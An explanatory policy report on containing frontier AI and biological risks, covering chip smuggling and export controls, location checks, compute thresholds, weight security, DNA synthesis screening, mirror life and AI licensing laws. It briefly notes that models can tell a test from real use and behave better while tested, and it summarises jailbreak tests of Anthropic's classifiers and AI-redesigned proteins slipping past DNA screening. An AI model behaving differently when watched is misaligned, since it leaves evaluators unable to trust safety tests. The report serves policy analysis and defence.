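The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That many H100s in one place, running at 40% of their top speed, could repeat Grok 4's training run in about three and a half months. The quantity is large enough to matter, although the comparison exaggerates what any one buyer could do because the smuggled chips are scattered among many.

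Prosecutors have brought several large cases. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026 it charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over a scheme in which a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers. CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026) reports that a federal indictment on 8 December accused the head of a Chinese electronics company of conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips.

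At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly admitted for the first time that smugglers had taken the company's chips into China. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled," he said. A main subject of the hearing was the dealings of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

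Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, maintained that the company had complied with export controls but told senators that it could not control how its chips moved through the supply chain (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators were sceptical, partly because Huang had an undisclosed relationship with a Megaspeed executive, but a manufacturer does lose track of its products after a few resales. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, raised related concerns in his opening statement (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, which customs inspections can't prevent because no chips are shipped to China.

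Foreign factories can also supply restricted chips by mistake. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, TSMC believed it was working for another customer when it made more than two million processor dies that ended up with Huawei. American rules now presume that certain advanced designs are restricted AI chips unless the designer is on an approved list or the factory can show otherwise. The November rule gives factories fewer ways to show that a design is not restricted.

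### Checking where a chip is

A chip could help to prove its own location. A server in a known place sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the time this takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2.

If a chip answers a server within two thousandths of a second, it is at most 300 kilometres away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in China. A slow answer proves little, because even a nearby chip can be on a slow network. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location.

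Such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which warehouse it is in.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and uses communication delays and other data from servers to judge whether the chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*,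 reports that the company is also setting up a national security team. But Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and it sells millions of chips a year, far more than the software now covers.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the proposed chip-tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's own staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account, though Nvidia's later announcement makes it more believable.

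Congress is close to making some form of tracking compulsory. The House has added three bills to its final version of the annual defence bill. On 9 December, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on course to pass the defence bill within days. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

- **The Chip Security Act** would require location tracking or another way to monitor advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
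- **The AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also cover remote access and let Congress block licences for other advanced chips within 30 days.
- **The MATCH Act** would restrict the sale of chip-making equipment to China and require companies such as ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted machines there. Allies would have 150 days to bring their own rules into line.

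The Chip Security Act may turn out to be fairly weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the version a House committee passed in March provides only for "periodic" inspections. If the dates are predictable, chip owners may have time to put their inventory in order beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors rely on short notice. Inspections are also only one of several options, and the Commerce Department would decide which to require. Rehman adds that it would have up to a year to impose the first requirements. Rehman has no legal training, but these points don't require it.

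Servicing rules may matter more than they seem to. Lithography machines need spare parts and specialist maintenance, so a ban on servicing would affect machines that Chinese factories already own. It would also be expensive for ASML, which expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China. Negotiators dropped an outright ban and chose to require permission for servicing instead.

Some researchers want chips that do more than report their location. A chip might stop working unless its owner renews a licence, or keep a signed record of its work so that an inspector could check the size of a training run. Nvidia's newer chips can already prove that they are genuine and running approved software, but nobody has deployed the more ambitious functions widely. Buyers may not want these functions. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20,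 and the company denied that its chips had any.

A choke point slows a rival only while the government that controls it wants to use it, and Washington's wishes are also uncertain. Last year the White House backed Nvidia's successful campaign to remove a similar measure from the defence bill. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still saw no need for further limits on older Nvidia chips.

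### Counting training compute

Governments also use compute to decide which developers to regulate. For most language models, a good approximation of the operations in the main training run is

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the 10²⁵ threshold over which the European Union presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", but below the 10²⁶ threshold used to define frontier models in a California law that took effect in January 2026.

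Such thresholds are popular because developers can calculate a model's training compute before they start, and small companies and universities use far less than the limit. But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable every year as methods improve. Gemma 2 27B matched GPT-4 with a tenth of the compute and falls below the European threshold that GPT-4 exceeds. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, GPT-5 is below California's threshold, although it scored higher than Grok 4, which used five times the threshold amount.

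Suppose the compute needed for some dangerous skill falls threefold a year. If the first model to achieve the skill needs 10²⁶ operations, models built about two years later will need only 10²⁵. A regulator could keep lowering the compute threshold, but the lower threshold would cover more and more harmless models.

Developers also get better results from the same weights by using more compute when the model runs. A model can reason for longer, or produce many answers and choose among them. In December 2024 OpenAI tested an early version of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The model solved 75.7% of the puzzles at one setting and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. The extra compute was not part of training, so a training threshold would not distinguish between the two settings.

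Heavy use of compute at run time makes thresholds on training compute less useful, but it gives chip controls another purpose. A chip shortage can still limit anyone who needs thousands of chips to get the best performance from a stolen or published model. Chip controls can't stop a group that needs only one successful attack, because a few attempts with a published model need too little compute.

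### Protecting weights from theft

A model's weights are small for something so valuable. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a thief copies the weights, the developer loses control of them just as if it had published them.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways an attacker might steal weights. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop.

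| Security level | Strongest attacker it should usually stop | That attacker's budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker making an opportunistic attempt | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion |

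Some of RAND's recommendations are ordinary good practice, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access and hiring outsiders to test the defences. Others are harder, such as screening and monitoring staff and keeping weights encrypted even while a model is running. RAND concluded that the highest level of security was not yet possible, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

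In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections for one of its models, requiring two people to authorise access to the weights and limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Copying a terabyte takes 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second but nearly four months at 100 kilobytes per second, which gives security staff much more time to notice a theft. Anthropic said these measures should stop most criminals and other non-state attackers, but did not claim that they would stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states.

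Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended RAND's second security level for models that could substantially help with weapons or hacking, and the fourth for models that could fully automate AI research. These levels were targets and did not describe the company's existing defences. When Anthropic revised its own policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's judgement in giving the highest level as an example of a safeguard that no company could achieve alone.

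Insiders make containment harder. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential documents about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese firms. Ding took designs, not model weights, but a developer has to trust many engineers with both.

The US AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of some closed models, but the November rule formally removed that requirement. The change matters mainly for companies that want to move their models abroad, because thieves would have ignored the requirement anyway.

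### Whom each measure can stop

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, combine these measures into a plan for nonproliferation. They take the nuclear comparison seriously, with chips in the place of uranium, and propose three pillars:

- **Compute security:** governments should know where advanced chips are and keep smugglers from supplying dangerous groups.
- **Information security:** developers and governments should protect the weights of the most advanced models.
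- **AI security:** companies should detect and block malicious use of their models, much as DNA suppliers check orders for known pathogens.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that technical fixes are easier than the other work. They call adding location checks to chips a "tame" problem because it has a clear solution. "Wicked" problems require constant adjustment, and these include enforcing export controls, verifying that an owner has scrapped old chips, and guarding against insiders without slowing everyone's work.

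The safeguards in their third pillar can work fairly well on a closed model. In early 2025 Anthropic reported a test of classifiers, which are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Against 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get forbidden answers, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a public contest soon afterwards, four participants still got through all eight levels. But a company can fix such weaknesses as it finds them, as long as the model stays closed.

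| Measure | Rival state | Company | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on chips and chip-making machines | Can slow it for years, until it makes its own | Strong, unless a state helps it or it can rent chips elsewhere | Weak, because a few chips are enough to run a published model |
| Chip location checks | Can expose smuggling, but do not cover its own chips | Strong deterrent for cloud providers and resellers | Weak |
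| Training-compute thresholds | None unless it agrees to them | Useful for the largest developers | None |
| Weight security | Weak below RAND's top levels | Strong against ordinary theft | Strong while the weights stay secret |
| Safeguards on closed models | Weak, because it can build its own | Can make copying a model's abilities harder | Fairly strong, until an open-weight model is good enough |

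Hendrycks and colleagues aim their nonproliferation plan at "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states, and rely on deterrence between great powers to deal with China. American chip controls, by contrast, are meant mainly to slow China. The two aims can conflict, because a worldwide system for keeping chips from terrorists would need China's help, and China has little reason to help enforce rules against itself.

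Published weights are the main weakness in all three pillars when the threat comes from small groups. Terrorists don't need to smuggle chips, steal a model from a laboratory or get past a company's safeguards if they can download a model that is good enough. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, the United States cannot simply forbid their release by law. Chip controls may delay these models by slowing the companies that build them. But the controls may also encourage publication, because a company without enough chips to serve its customers can still win users by letting them run the model on their own hardware.

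## Can dangerous biology be held back at DNA suppliers and laboratories?

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton AI researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that AI may make biological information easier to get. But they say a would-be bioterrorist must still obtain materials, find specialised equipment and apply "tacit know-how", the practical skill that people learn mostly by doing. They want governments to guard those later steps, partly because this also works against attackers who never use AI.

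### What an attacker needs

Information is probably the easiest of these to obtain. Scientists have published the genomes of many dangerous viruses, including smallpox and the 1918 influenza. Materials used to be much harder to get, because an attacker had to find a pathogen in nature or steal it from a laboratory. Made-to-order DNA has weakened that barrier. Researchers built a poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002 and reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus a few years later. In 2006 a journalist bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not properly vetted the order. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) lists this purchase among the reasons governments took an interest.

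Much of the equipment is standard in laboratories, and some of it is sold second-hand. It is harder to acquire the skills to grow the organism without contaminating it, check that it is the right one, keep it alive and find a way to spread it.

Because an attacker needs all of these things, the chances multiply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a group has a 30% chance of clearing each of four hurdles. Its chance of clearing them all is

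0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8%.

Removing one hurdle raises this to only 2.7%, while doubling the chance of clearing each hurdle raises it to 13%. An AI model that helped a little with every hurdle could therefore be more dangerous than one that removed a single hurdle.

Money and scientific training do not guarantee that a group can make a working biological weapon. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo was rich, and the head of its biological work had been a graduate student in virology. In 1990 members drove around the Tokyo area spraying what they believed was botulinum toxin, and nobody appears to have fallen ill. In 1993 they sprayed anthrax from the roof of their Tokyo building. Neighbours complained about the smell, but the anthrax was a harmless vaccine strain. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 report by the Center for a New American Security, and concluded that chemical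 weapons had been easier for the sect to make. In 1995 the sect released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people.

Aum had neither made-to-order DNA nor an AI adviser, and it is only one case. The anthrax letters sent to American journalists and politicians in 2001, which killed five people, point the other way. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory. If so, he already had the pathogen, the equipment and the skill, and no check on DNA orders would have stopped him.

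### Can AI replace laboratory training?

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

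Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no technical instruction, and had to work out which supplies to ask for. Their five tasks together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the virus was a harmless one that scientists use to carry genes into cells.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), and the difference was not significant. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

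AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did it about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group got through 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. The models were much less useful for assembling DNA, where they often recommended the wrong sequences and supplies. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

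So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (substantial help).

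The set-up was easier than real life in some ways, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and separated the work into distinct tasks. But participants could not study at home and had only eight weeks, whereas a determined group might take years.

The models of late 2026 are far more capable than the ones in this trial, so the upper limit of 2.6 does not apply to them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. They point out that newer tools built for biology make fewer mistakes in analysing sequences, the task on which their participants got bad advice, and that novices will get better at using AI. Software that can run automated laboratory equipment could also reduce the need for manual skill. The trial also doesn't show how much AI helps trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

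### How a supplier checks an order

If advice keeps improving, the physical steps matter more, and the purchase of DNA is the one that policymakers have concentrated on. A supplier that follows American or British guidance handles an order roughly like this:

1. The customer submits the sequence. If it contains a "sequence of concern", meaning a stretch of DNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, the customer should say so and explain the intended use. The supplier verifies the identity of every customer.
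2. Software compares the order, section by section, with databases of known organisms. It flags a section whose closest match is a listed pathogen or toxin, unless a harmless organism has the same sequence.
3. For a flagged order, the supplier checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. British guidance, as *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes it, sometimes calls for proof that the customer may legally hold the sequence.
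4. A member of staff with biological training reviews the match and the customer's answers.
5. The supplier ships the order, or refuses it and reports the customer to the authorities.

People need to review flagged orders because dangerous orders are so rare that most flags are false alarms. Suppose one order in 100,000 is malicious, and the software mistakenly flags 1% of harmless orders. Even if it catches every malicious order, staff will see about 1,000 false alarms for each real threat. Most flagged customers are legitimate researchers, such as those developing vaccines, and they will switch suppliers if the questions take too long.

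The American framework of 2024 started by screening DNA orders in sections of 200 nucleotides (the chemical units of DNA) and planned to reduce them to 50. Shorter sections make it harder for an attacker to hide a dangerous sequence in a small order, but they are also more likely to match DNA from harmless relatives of a pathogen.

### Coverage and cost

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide visibly screen their orders. This count probably understates how much DNA is screened, because the largest companies are among the 69 and some of the others may screen without advertising it. But researchers interviewed in 15 African countries said their suppliers did little or no screening.

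Belonging to a screening scheme does not guarantee that a supplier screens well. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six shipped fragments, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen. Together, the fragments were enough to reconstruct the virus. Each supplier saw only its own part of the purchase, and suppliers have no routine way to share information about customers.

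Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that also helped pay for the Hong trial, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030. It also wants 90% of them to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, according to Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. If both targets were met exactly and the 90% applied to suppliers that screen, a supplier picked at random would catch a dangerous order

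0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

of the time. Somebody who placed the same order with three random suppliers would then have a 63% chance of getting it from at least one. But there would be a 98% chance that at least one supplier noticed. Reporting a suspicious customer may therefore achieve more than refusing the sale, provided that someone investigates quickly.

The calculation assumes that an attacker can't tell which suppliers are careless. Monrad and colleagues want to preserve that uncertainty, but this may be difficult because scientists who must buy from certified suppliers need to know which ones are certified. Anyone else who learns this can work out which suppliers aren't.

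Screening is cheap compared with most measures for AI. Free software is available, and *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that estimated about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Any such estimate depends on a guess about how likely an attack is. If the benefit is proportional to that likelihood and the true likelihood is a third of what was assumed, the return falls to about £1.17, barely more than the cost.

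Suppliers that screen orders also lose customers to those that don't, which can charge less and ship sooner. This helps explain why large American suppliers have asked Congress to make screening compulsory for everyone. Mehta and Hopkins support a mandate but note that it could entrench these large companies, which can absorb the cost more easily.

Benchtop synthesizers let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it from a supplier. The practical remedy is to build the machine so that it contacts a screening service before each job and doesn't run if the service rejects the sequence. Most machines that laboratories already own don't do this.

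### Proteins that AI has redesigned

Checking DNA orders against known dangers works only if new dangers have similar sequences. Proteins with quite different sequences can do the same job, and AI design tools are good at finding them. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether screening software would detect such proteins. According to heise online's *Study*, they used an openly available AI tool to produce more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems.

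Thousands of variants got through, and the weakest system flagged only about 23% of all the variants. Wittmann and colleagues told the software makers before publishing and helped them write a fix, after which the systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 97% covers only the variants most likely to be harmful.

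Nobody made the proteins, so it is unknown how many would have worked. Many probably would not, since changing a protein's sequence often stops it from working. However, Zakaria and colleagues report that in later tests of the updated software on fragments of redesigned sequences, results varied from one system to another. The fix also depended on knowing which proteins to worry about. Natalio Krasnogor, a computer scientist who commented on the study for the Science Media Centre, thinks the harder task will be predicting the dangers of proteins that have no known counterpart.

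### What is binding in December 2026

The United States attaches its screening rules to research grants. The Biden administration's 2024 framework required federally funded scientists to buy DNA from suppliers that screened, starting on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump signed an executive order on biological research, which gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The order was also meant to extend screening to research without federal money, which makes up an estimated 25% of American work on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

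The replacement came 15 months late, on 5 November 2026. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, scientists with federal life-science grants will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must not run any job that the screening software has not authorised, except in limited offline use.

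The new policy is considerably stricter than the one it replaces. The NIST tests replace suppliers' own assurances, and a scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One person's violation can also count against their whole university. But the policy is being phased in and will not be fully in force until October 2027, and it does not cover privately funded laboratories, which the 2025 order aimed to include.

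王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports what American biologists told the journal Science about new US rules on synthetic DNA. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but worries that a terrorist could still assemble something dangerous from pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that it applies only to new benchtop machines. Manufacturers may offer to buy back old ones but don't have to. She adds that biologists have many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, though he doubts NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly.

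Two bipartisan bills would close the largest gap by covering private customers too. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced one in January 2026. A group of representatives introduced the other at the end of August, and it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Sponsors will have to reintroduce either bill if it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

British suppliers have had detailed government guidance since October 2024, but it is voluntary. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering legislation. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every business selling synthetic DNA in the EU to carry out screening, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027.

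| Place | Rule on DNA screening | Whom it binds | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Scientists with federal life-science funding, and the suppliers that want their business | Full force in October 2027; bills to cover everyone |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody | Possible legislation |
| European Union | No common rule yet | Nobody | Biotech Act, expected in 2027 |

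Other laws in all three places ban biological weapons and restrict who may hold certain pathogens. They mostly leave suppliers to decide how to check an order.

The November policy puts pressure only on companies that want to sell to federally funded scientists, but a law covering every American customer would also require foreign companies selling to them to screen. Buyers in the United States account for about 30% to 40% of the world's spending on synthetic DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins estimate that such a law could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. The other half includes purchases within China, which has no national screening rule, although its largest suppliers have joined the industry consortium.

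The executive order of May 2025 also covered work inside laboratories. On 28 July 2026 the White House banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could give a pathogen more harmful properties and seriously damage society. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) lists seven such outcomes, among them spreading more easily, infecting new hosts, evading vaccines and reviving an extinct pathogen. Scientists and their institutions must identify borderline projects themselves, and a new independent board reviews them for all federal agencies. The White House gave the agencies 120 days, until late November, to explain how they would apply the ban.

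SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter rules fear the new rules' vague wording will cause confusion. Virologists may abandon useful vaccine work because it might count as dangerous, or decide that a risky experiment does not.

### Limits on biological AI models

Specialised AI tools matter to biology as well as chatbots, and Zakaria and colleagues divide them into three kinds. Some, such as AlphaFold, predict the shape of a protein and mainly help people understand existing biology. Others design new proteins, as in the Wittmann study. The third kind, genome models such as the Evo family, learn from the DNA of many species and can write long stretches of it. Researchers have used Evo to design complete, working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria.

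Developers can try to make such a model safer by limiting what it learns. Evo 2, released in 2025, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants. But its weights are public, and other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training it further on genomes of that kind. Epoch AI reviewed about 375 biological models in early 2025 and found safeguards on only 3%.

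Governments briefly had a compute threshold for these models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the level it set for general models. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion nucleotides, so its training took roughly

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴

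operations, more than 20 times the limit. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Evo 2 falls well below the general thresholds in European and Californian law, which is a reminder that a small model trained on the right data can matter more than a large one.

Data may be easier to control than models. Most genetic sequences have been public for years and cannot be withdrawn, but a sequence alone does not show how easily a virus spreads or how many people it kills. Measurements linking mutations to those traits are scarce because they require difficult and sometimes dangerous experiments. Some biosecurity researchers therefore want to restrict access to new data of this kind and leave the rest open. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats biological data, specialised tools and general-purpose AI as separate problems that need different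 rules. The American ban on funding gain-of-function work may incidentally reduce the supply of the most sensitive data.

Developers could also keep the most capable tools on their own servers and check who requests access, much as DNA suppliers check their customers. This would be a real burden on academic biologists, who expect to download tools and adapt them. It would also not restrict the tools they have already downloaded.

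### Mirror life

All these measures try to control something that already exists. With mirror life, scientists are trying to stop before there is anything to control.

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms, mirror images of each other like a left and a right hand. Living things use only one form of each. Their proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Nobody has yet made one, or even built an ordinary bacterium entirely from non-living parts.

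In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in Science, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They argued that because an immune system recognises bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, it might not detect a mirror bacterium until the infection was overwhelming. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would also have trouble attacking it. If the bacterium could find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and crops with little to stop it. The scientists thought the first mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They asked researchers not to make one, and funders not to support the work, unless new evidence showed it would be safe.

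Some of the signatories were giving up their own plans, which gave the warning more weight than it would have had from outsiders. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, for example, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped when she understood the danger. Scientists and funders have since discussed the warning at meetings in Paris and Manchester, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. However, a laboratory that ignored this recommendation would generally be breaking no law aimed at mirror life.

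The dissenters mostly object to the timing. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, compared the proposal to banning the transistor because of cybercrime that was still 30 years away. Others doubt that mirror bacteria would survive in the wild, because most of the food there has the wrong handedness. The scientists who issued the warning replied that some nutrients have no handedness, and that engineers could enable a mirror bacterium to use others. The obvious way to settle the question is to build a mirror bacterium, which these scientists want to prevent.

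Scientists would currently give up very little by not creating mirror bacteria. Mirror-image molecules are promising as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make the smaller ones without a living mirror cell. The scientists who paused gene-splicing experiments before Asilomar gave up more, since they could already do the work.

The harder decision is where research toward a mirror cell should stop. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, who builds mirror-image enzymes, has argued that worries about a mirror organism that is still far off should not halt useful research on molecules. Much of the disagreement concerns a mirror ribosome, a reversed copy of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. It could produce large mirror proteins for medicine, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. In 2022 Zhu's laboratory reported making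 mirror-image versions of the RNA that forms the core of a bacterial ribosome, so scientists may have to choose a stopping point long before anyone is close to creating a mirror organism.

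## What would laws, inspections and treaties have to do?

UNESCO's bioethics committee can recommend a moratorium on mirror cells, but it cannot inspect or close a laboratory. Similarly, frontier AI companies have promised a good deal of caution, but few governments could enforce those promises. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Suleyman as now saying "there is no path forward without regulation".

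### A licensing system, step by step

To contain frontier models in Suleyman's full sense, a country would need a law that lets somebody refuse a model before it spreads and shut it down afterwards. A complete system would work roughly like this:

1. A developer finds out whether the law covers it. The trigger could be the compute used in a training run, the developer's size, or the results of early tests.
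2. The developer assesses the risks of misuse, theft and loss of control, and explains what it will do about them.
3. Testers who do not work for the developer check that assessment and try to make the model do dangerous things.
4. A regulator permits the next stage, attaches conditions, or refuses.
5. The developer and the regulator monitor the model in use, and the developer reports serious incidents by a deadline.
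6. If something goes wrong, an official with clear authority orders the developer to restrict the model or turn it off, and checks that it has done so.

Permission is the hardest step to time. Before training, a regulator can judge the developer's security, but nobody knows what the model will be able to do. After training, testers can find out, but by then a thief could take the weights, and the developer may already be using the model inside the company. Once the developer has published the weights, refusing permission is pointless. A regulator would therefore have to decide at least three times: before training, before internal use and before release.

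Outside testing also has a statistical limit. Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model and every attempt fails. The true success rate could still be about 0.3%, because

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%,

so a model with that rate would pass the test one time in twenty. At the same rate, 100,000 attempts by criminals would succeed about 300 times. Models can also sometimes tell a test from real use and behave better during the test.

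Testing will often fail to settle whether a model is safe, so a lot depends on who has to prove what. Drug regulators make the manufacturer show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. The opposite rule lets a product onto the market unless the government can prove that it is dangerous. When the evidence is thin, the first rule would usually keep a model off the market, while the second would usually allow it.

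### What the law requires in December 2026

| Place | Trigger | Risk assessment | Outside testing | Permission | Monitoring | Power to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union (AI Act) | 10²⁵ training operations | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| California (SB 53) | 10²⁶ operations | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | 10²⁶ operations | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
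| United States (federal) | None | Voluntary | Voluntary | No | Voluntary | No dedicated power |
| United Kingdom | None | Voluntary | Voluntary | No | Voluntary | No dedicated power |
| China | Launch of a public AI service | Yes, mainly of content | Partly | Yes, before launch | Yes | Yes |

The European law is the strongest of the Western ones. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to test a model, order its developer to restrict or recall it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue. But a developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model.

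California makes large AI developers publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It can fine them up to $1 million per violation. It does not require outside testing or give any official the power to stop a model.

China comes closest to licensing. A company has to register a public chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration before launching it, and officials may test it first. But the checks concentrate on illegal and politically forbidden content, and a company does not need to register a model it uses only internally. None of the six governments requires permission before training.

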